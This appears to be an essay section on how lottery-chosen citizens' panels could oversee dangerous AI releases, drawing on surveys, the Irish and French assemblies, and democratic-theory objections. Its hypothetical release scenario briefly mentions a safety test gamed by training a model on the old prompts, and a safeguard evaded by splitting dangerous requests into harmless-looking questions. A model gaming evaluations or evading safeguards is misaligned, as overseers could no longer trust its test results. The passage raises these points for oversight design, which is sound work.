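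Participants in these exercises usually ask for disclosure. Meta's participants would accept a human-like chatbot if users knew it was a chatbot, and Taiwan's wanted to know who had paid for an advert. Participants also want someone to be held responsible for harm. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of Americans put legal liability for AI companies among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, and Taiwan's assembly demanded legal liability for platforms.

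Agreement can be surprisingly wide. Huang and colleagues measured how divided participants in the 2023 Anthropic project were on each statement by subtracting the absolute difference between the shares who agreed and disagreed from 1. A statement that 80% supported and 5% opposed would score 0.25, while an even split would score 1. The median score was 0.25, which suggests that Americans are much less divided about chatbots than about most political subjects.

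But some of this agreement arose because the statements were vague. The public constitution required the model to reflect all sides of a situation and to avoid endorsing misinformation. These principles can conflict, for example when someone asks whether a vaccine causes autism. The researchers did not ask participants which principle should take priority in such cases, and left the choice to the model. A panel would have to settle these conflicts, because otherwise a developer could follow either principle and claim that the public asked for it.

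### Where they disagree

The sharpest disagreement in the same project was over whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences and rights, or personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The two statements, one for each position, failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them, so the constitution took no position on the question. Leaving out disputed statements is a reasonable way to write rules that everyone can accept, but it would not work for a release decision. A panel that cannot agree on how to balance drug research against the risk of an epidemic still has to approve or reject the release.

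Claude's users also disagreed about how cautious AI should be. In the interviews, 11.7% complained that AI is too restricted, while 10.8% thought it too permissive or too ready to agree with people. A company could justify either loosening or tightening its safeguards if it read only one group's complaints.

Concerns also vary by region. About 18% of the users in North America and 19% in Oceania raised governance as a concern, compared with 12% in East Asia, where users worried more than average about losing the ability to think for themselves. These users are not typical of their countries, so the differences are only a rough guide, but they suggest that American and Japanese panels would spend their time differently.

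People also disagree about whether to slow AI down. In the Public Record survey, 27% of Americans chose slowing development for safety as one of their top three measures, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. The second group may include people who would support a slowdown and others who only want better tests. People who used AI every day, both at work and at home, were much less inclined to slow or stop it, but they wanted government involvement about as much as everyone else (74%, compared with 71%). A developer that drew a panel from its most active users would therefore get members who supported regulation but were less likely to vote for a delay.

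## What a panel may decide, and who must act on it

Sponsors of public deliberations on AI have mostly wanted opinions about chatbots. A panel that oversees dangerous models would need tasks that people without technical training can do well, and someone who has to act on its conclusions.

### Four tasks

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance:

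- setting values and deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- diagnosing a technical incident;
- choosing how to respond to an emergency;
- reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

A lay panel is well suited to making value judgments. The question of whether a new drug is worth a slightly higher chance of an epidemic, for example, has no technical answer, and it doesn't need to be settled within hours. The French climate convention did similar work when it turned a national emissions target into policies and considered who should bear the costs.

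When a model does something its developer did not expect, specialists should read the logs, reproduce the behaviour and find the cause before it happens again. Sharing the details with a whole assembly could also spread a dangerous method. But diagnosis still requires a value judgement about how sure evaluators must be before they call a result a failure. A stricter standard of proof protects the developer from false alarms but leaves the public less protected. The panel could choose that standard beforehand.

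Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but they also need public authority for what they do. The panel can give them this authority in advance, within set limits. For example, it might let a regulator take a model offline for 14 days without a hearing, but not read customers' conversations. A time limit matters because officials may be slow to give up emergency powers. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Some emergencies will not fit any limits written beforehand, so the panel could let officials exceed them if they say so publicly and explain why to the panel within a week.

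Lay members are also suited to reviewing conduct, because they compare what people did with rules that already existed. They need specialists to establish the facts, but juries regularly judge whether someone was honest or careless. The main danger is hindsight. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision worse when they knew it had turned out badly. A panel should therefore judge executives by what they knew at the time, and sometimes examine a risky release that happened to do no harm.

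### A failed test four days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday an embedded evaluator reports that the model gave usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in 4 of 200 attempts, or 2%. The panel had set the limit at 1% nine months earlier. The developer could reasonably call this bad luck, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would still give such instructions four or more times in about 14% of such tests.

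With rules already in place, the next steps could be:

1. On Monday, the evaluator tells the company, the regulator and the panel's secretariat at the same time, so the company cannot keep the result to itself.
2. The regulator stops the release for up to 21 days. It does not need to call the panel, whose rule treats a disputed failure as a failure until someone shows otherwise.
3. By Thursday, specialists have run the test 2,000 times and found 38 failures, or 1.9%. A model with a true rate of 1% would do that badly less than once in a thousand tests. They also find the cause, a safeguard that misses dangerous requests when a user splits them into several harmless-looking questions.
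4. The company repairs the safeguard. The evaluator tests the model again with new prompts, since the company could have trained it to pass the old ones.
5. If the model passes, the company releases it. If the company wants an exception, the panel meets and hears the arguments for and against.
6. Three months later, the panel reviews what everyone did, including whether any executive put pressure on the evaluator.

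The panel's own vote matters most if the company asks for an exception. The company might argue that a rival already sells a model that fails 3% of the time, so a delay would protect nobody. Specialists can check the figure, but the panel has to decide whether to keep a standard that others ignore. The panel should be reluctant to grant the exception, because the next developer could cite it when asking for its own.

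### From advice to a veto

How much the panel can do about Friday's release depends on its powers.

| Power | Effect on Friday's release | Law or contract it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The panel urges a delay, and the company may ignore it | None, though a contract could guarantee access to test results |
| Duty to respond | The company may go ahead, but has to publish its reasons | A contract, or a law with a deadline and a penalty |
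| Agenda-setting | The board or legislature has to discuss the failed test | A change to the company's bylaws or the legislature's rules |
| Referral to a vote | Shareholders, legislators or the public decide, probably months later | The company's charter, or a law or constitution that allows a referendum |
| Condition for public contracts | The company may go ahead but loses government customers | Procurement law or regulations |
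| Veto | The release stops | A licensing law, or a special share in the company |

A duty to respond is useful here only if the response is due before the release. The 60 or 90 days that California gives its officials would be far too long. A condition for public contracts, the power Frazier proposes for his council, would affect a company with large government sales much more than one that sells mainly to consumers.

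Company law already allows something close to a veto. Anthropic's Trust holds a special share, and a panel could hold one that carries the right to block certain releases. The company's charter would also have to prevent stockholders from cancelling that right without the panel's consent.

A panel veto written into US federal law would conflict with the Constitution if a lottery alone chose the members, because the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint anyone who exercises significant federal authority. A department head could formally appoint the people the lottery picked, or the law could require an official to turn the panel's decision into an order unless she published reasons for refusing.

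Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies with a narrower veto, over training on people's data. The assemblies could also attach conditions to their consent. European law would have to change first, because it treats consent as something each person gives. The framework draws on the principle that people should be able to withdraw consent later. Withdrawal is difficult after training because developers can't reliably remove one person's data from a model, so the assemblies would have to use their veto before training.

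### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, arrange the transfer of power on a scale from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** the company or government decides alone.
- **Level 1:** it asks a democratic process for advice when it wants some.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or rejects it under a procedure fixed beforehand.
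- **Level 3:** the rule is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the panel's remit.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically under a set condition, such as a plan to deploy a new model.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes run.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 when it rules on individual posts and at level 1 when it advises on policy, though they note that the board was not designed to represent the public. A rule can also bind a company for a limited time, such as two years.

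Actual panels don't always gain powers in the order of the scale. Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council chooses most of its own topics, a highest-level power, but parliament can refuse every recommendation, so its results are at level 1. For AI, the reverse combination of a strong decision power and no control over the agenda would be worse. A level 3 panel could have an absolute veto and never use it if the developer decides when the panel meets. The developer might well be more restrained by a level 2 decision that is automatically required for every large release.

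Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is stronger when it harms outsiders, when they cannot easily avoid the harm, and when the harm is large enough to justify the expense of handing it over. Releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen meets all three conditions. A chatbot's tone usually doesn't, because people who dislike it can use another chatbot. They also warn against giving binding power to a process that is not yet good enough, since a company could then have to carry out a badly made decision.

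### Ireland's route to a vote

Ireland has the best-known examples of lottery panels that led to major changes. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It supported same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved the change in a 2015 referendum.

An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then considered abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. In 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow it regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee studied their report and recommended a somewhat narrower law. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove it.

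The assembly had no power to call that referendum. Ireland can only change its constitution by popular vote, so voters would have made the final decision in any case. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) explains that many politicians already thought the law had to change but involved citizens because they feared a backlash from voters. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026) make a similar point about Fort Collins, Colorado, where the city council put a citizens' assembly's recommendation on the ballot. They think elected officials tend to give up authority only when they want to avoid accountability for a hard decision.

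Other Irish proposals did less well. The Convention also wanted to let 16-year-olds vote, but no referendum followed. In 2015, 73% of voters rejected its proposal to let younger people run for president. In 2024, 68% of voters rejected an amendment on the family and 74% rejected one on care. An earlier assembly had called for changes on both subjects, but the government had altered the assembly's wording, so voters were not directly judging its proposals.

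A referendum could settle a lasting rule, such as whether frontier developers need a licence, but it is too slow for deciding on a model due for release within days. Although the United States holds no national referendums, Californians vote on state laws. A panel there could propose a licensing rule for the ballot if the legislature gave it that power.

### Who counted the French proposals

The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lottery, met over nine months at a cost of €6.7 million and made 149 proposals in June 2020. According to Courant's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021), President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. He then rejected three of them, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit.

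Accounts of what he promised for the other 146 differ. A parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat* refers to an unfiltered discussion of them, while the International Energy Agency's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* describes a commitment to carry them out. A developer that sets up a panel should state in writing which of the two it is promising.

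Published counts of how many proposals France adopted range from under 10% to nearly all. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, reported the government's own figures. Courant, a political scientist who observed the meetings, and the campaign group European Alternatives looked at what happened around the 2021 climate law. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) studied a longer period in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, and Pfeffer tried to establish which policies the proposals had caused.

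| Count | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French government, February 2021 | Measures it considered done or under way | 75 done, 71 under way |
| Courant, June 2021 | Proposals in the government's bill or direct orders | 10% unchanged, 37% modified or weakened, 53% rejected |
| European Alternatives | Proposals "effectively implemented" after the climate law | 15 proposals, under 10% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Proposals implemented as written or in modified form | 20% as written, 51% modified |
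| Pfeffer, 2026 | Proposals that changed what the government did | About one in three |

The government's two figures add up to 146, or 98% of the proposals, including about 40 measures in a bill that parliament had not yet debated. Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of French climate groups, had already examined 51 measures that the government listed as partly or fully implemented, and found that about 30 fell well short of what the citizens had asked for. The network's separate *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that should have been in the 2021 budget bill but were missing.

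Much of the remaining disagreement comes from proposals that were weakened. The citizens wanted to ban advertising for the most polluting products, but the law banned it only for fossil fuels, according to the consultancy Carbone 4. Courant lists this among the proposals the government's bill left out, although someone else could count it as modified. A follow-up table published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) applies the label "partly implemented" to a proposal to end advertising that people cannot avoid, even though it notes that the law largely moved away from this aim.

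Pfeffer's figure is lower than Averchenkova and colleagues' 71% partly because it excludes measures that ministers would have adopted anyway. He and his co-authors used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys to estimate what would have happened without the convention. Their count is the most useful for judging a panel's influence, but it depends on a guess about events that never happened. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says France has implemented more than 60% of the proposals but does not explain the figure.

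In February 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their proposals, but rated the idea that citizens' conventions improve democracy 7.7, Natura Sciences reports. They had voted by 85% for a referendum on adding climate and biodiversity to Article 1 of the constitution, according to *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020). Macron agreed to hold one, but it never took place because both chambers of parliament first had to pass the same text, and they could not agree on the wording.

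Conditions in France were also unusually favourable. Pfeffer and his co-authors examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies in western Europe. Three had no effect on policy and two had very little. Pfeffer attributes the French assembly's greater effect to the president's public backing, legal help with drafting, and the press attention that followed.

None of the 488 recommendations is known to have stopped something a government had planned. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government preferred proposals for incentives to those for regulation. An AI panel's most important advice might be to stop or regulate a release, so French adoption rates probably overstate how often a developer or government would follow it.

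### Blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving lottery panels the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that members resemble the public when they arrive, but then learn and change their minds, so their final opinions may differ from the public's. If a panel's decision is binding, the rest of the public has to obey people whose reasoning it did not follow and whom it cannot vote out. Lafont calls this blind deference. She accepts panels that help citizens question their own views or challenge officials.

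*The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), by Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, also argues from equality that an election gives every voter a small share of power, whereas a lottery gives everyone a chance of power but leaves those not chosen with none. A national version of the 24-seat panel described earlier would seat 176 people in ten years, so an American adult's chance of serving in that time would be about one in 1.5 million.

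Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections are only one way to hold decision-makers to account. A panel can publish its evidence and reasons, its members soon return to ordinary life, and citizens could have the right to force a referendum on a decision they dislike. Voters also have to trust elected representatives on most subjects, just as they would a panel.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero disputes the assumption that elections produce accountability. Voters can punish bad decisions only if they know about them, and on complicated subjects most don't. The affected companies follow these subjects closely and can pressure politicians. In *Lottocracy* (2024) he defends replacing elected legislatures with lottery-chosen ones that each deal with a single subject. In an earlier version of the proposal, each legislature had 300 members serving staggered three-year terms.

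AI fits Guerrero's description of such a subject, since few voters could name a test that a model had failed. But even if voters cannot monitor politicians, a panel may be no easier to monitor, because its members are less well known and cannot be voted out. Ireland gives some support to both sides. The result of its 2018 referendum on abortion was close to that of the assembly's own vote, but in 2024 voters rejected changes that had begun with an assembly.

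The public may not defer to panels as readily as Lafont fears. Pfeffer describes survey experiments in the United States and Germany in which a citizens' assembly's endorsement of a carbon tax persuaded people no more than one from the government or an environmental group. Scientists' endorsements had the largest average effect. A panel should not expect people to accept its decision simply because a lottery chose its members.

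### An advisory panel and one with a veto

Lafont's objection has little force against an advisory panel, because nobody has to follow its advice. But such a panel could give politicians or executives an excuse. For example, a developer could release a model as planned and say it had consulted the public. Pfeffer found strong evidence that governments used assemblies to appear responsive without changing much. Publishing the panel's advice and the developer's response together before the release would make this harder.

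A veto is harder to defend. If the panel wrongly blocks a model, patients may wait longer for a drug, and if it wrongly approves one, people may die in an epidemic. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, the members who voted may have left. Publishing their reasons would help, but it would not let the public reverse the decision. Landemore's right to a referendum would, although it might take most of a year.

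Whether a panel's veto takes power from voters also depends on who held the power before the panel did. Vetoing a company executive's decision takes none from voters, because they never chose the executive, but vetoing a law passed by an elected legislature would take some away. The strongest reply to Lafont and Urbinati therefore applies to a panel that checks companies under a law the legislature can change.

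A temporary veto would answer more of the objection. Britain's House of Lords, which voters don't elect either, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A panel could hold back a release for 60 days, after which a named minister could allow it by publishing reasons. The public would then have an elected politician to blame. Industry pressure might lead ministers to overrule the panel every time, but the delay could still be useful. If the model can find weaknesses in hospital networks, for example, hospitals would have two months to repair them.

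### Whether AI needs another body

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI needs no added layer of public participation, because this would duplicate legislatures, courts and agencies, which already have democratic authority. He adds that participation takes time and money, so it can favour people who have both, and that participants may overlook moral problems they themselves create. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

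The French convention's cost gives this objection some force against advisory panels. A government that already knows what it wants could spend the money on inspectors instead. If the panel has a veto, duplication is a bigger problem than cost, because the panel might block a model that a regulator has approved on the same evidence.

Landemore's and Guerrero's criticisms of elected legislatures are a partial reply. If existing institutions give too much weight to wealthy or well-organised interests, a panel that resembles the population does not simply duplicate them. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies know more about their models than governments do, can act faster, and operate across borders. They also expect democratic methods to develop faster inside companies and then spread to government.

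But companies can also drop these methods when they become inconvenient. *Consensus Without Consequence* (Weil, 2026) argues that assemblies work best as complements to legislatures, and that bypassing elected politicians risks excluding the people who have to implement the results. Weil also thinks assemblies reproduce the problems of representation, information and accountability that they were supposed to solve.

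A panel inside the regulatory process would answer much of Himmelreich's objection. The regulator would license models and remain answerable to the legislature, while the panel would set the acceptable risk and review the regulator's conduct. This is close to the more democratic agencies he wants. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the regulator is already captured, because the regulator would still apply the panel's limits in each case.

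### When there is no time to meet

Suppose four developers each release a new model every two months. That makes 24 releases a year, or two for every monthly meeting, which is more than a panel could examine properly. If the panel had already set the thresholds and let evaluators apply them, it could use its meetings to deal with exceptions.

Some exceptions will still be urgent. The panel could keep five members on call, drawn by lot each month, but a group that small can easily disagree with the full panel. If 15 of 24 members wanted to continue a pause and nine wanted to end it, five members drawn at random would have a majority for ending it about a quarter of the time. The members on call should therefore be able to extend a pause for a few days, but only the full panel should be able to end one early.

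Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, worry that any such process would help less democratic countries catch up. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic systems can be slow but do not have to be, and that better decisions might speed up innovation, though this second claim is speculative. Setting thresholds in advance is a more practical answer, because a model that passes its tests is not delayed.

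### When the developer moves

A rule can apply to the place where a developer trains its models, the market where it sells them or the company itself. Rules that apply where training happens give developers a reason to build their next data centre in another country, although they cannot relocate an existing one in the four days before a release.

Rules about sales are harder to escape. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Companies can still withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model that could process images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But keeping a dangerous model off the European market would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a European hospital. A sales rule would also miss a model that the developer uses only internally.

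Rules written into a company's charter or contracts can still apply to it abroad, but they do not bind its rivals. If a foreign rival releases a similar model six months later, the panel's veto has delayed such a model by six months at most. Before voting, members should ask how far behind the competitors are and who would use the extra time to prepare. They should also ask whether their restraint would encourage other countries to slow down, as in the stag hunt, or only give those countries the lead.

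### When governments refuse

Governments can also refuse to act. During the Conference on the Future of Europe, which ended in May 2022, hundreds of randomly selected citizens deliberated alongside members of the European and national parliaments. Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký (2026) report in *Consulting Citizens?* that the EU's national governments have since declined to begin the treaty changes that would have followed. Politicians had taken part, but such changes require every member country's agreement.

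An AI panel in the same position could turn to a state government or a willing developer. The developer could sign a contract promising to delay any release that fails the panel's tests, and give an independent foundation the right to sue if it breaks that promise. If no developer agreed, the panel could still publish its thresholds and ask evaluators to report which models met them. Hospitals, insurers and other large customers could then write those thresholds into their own contracts.
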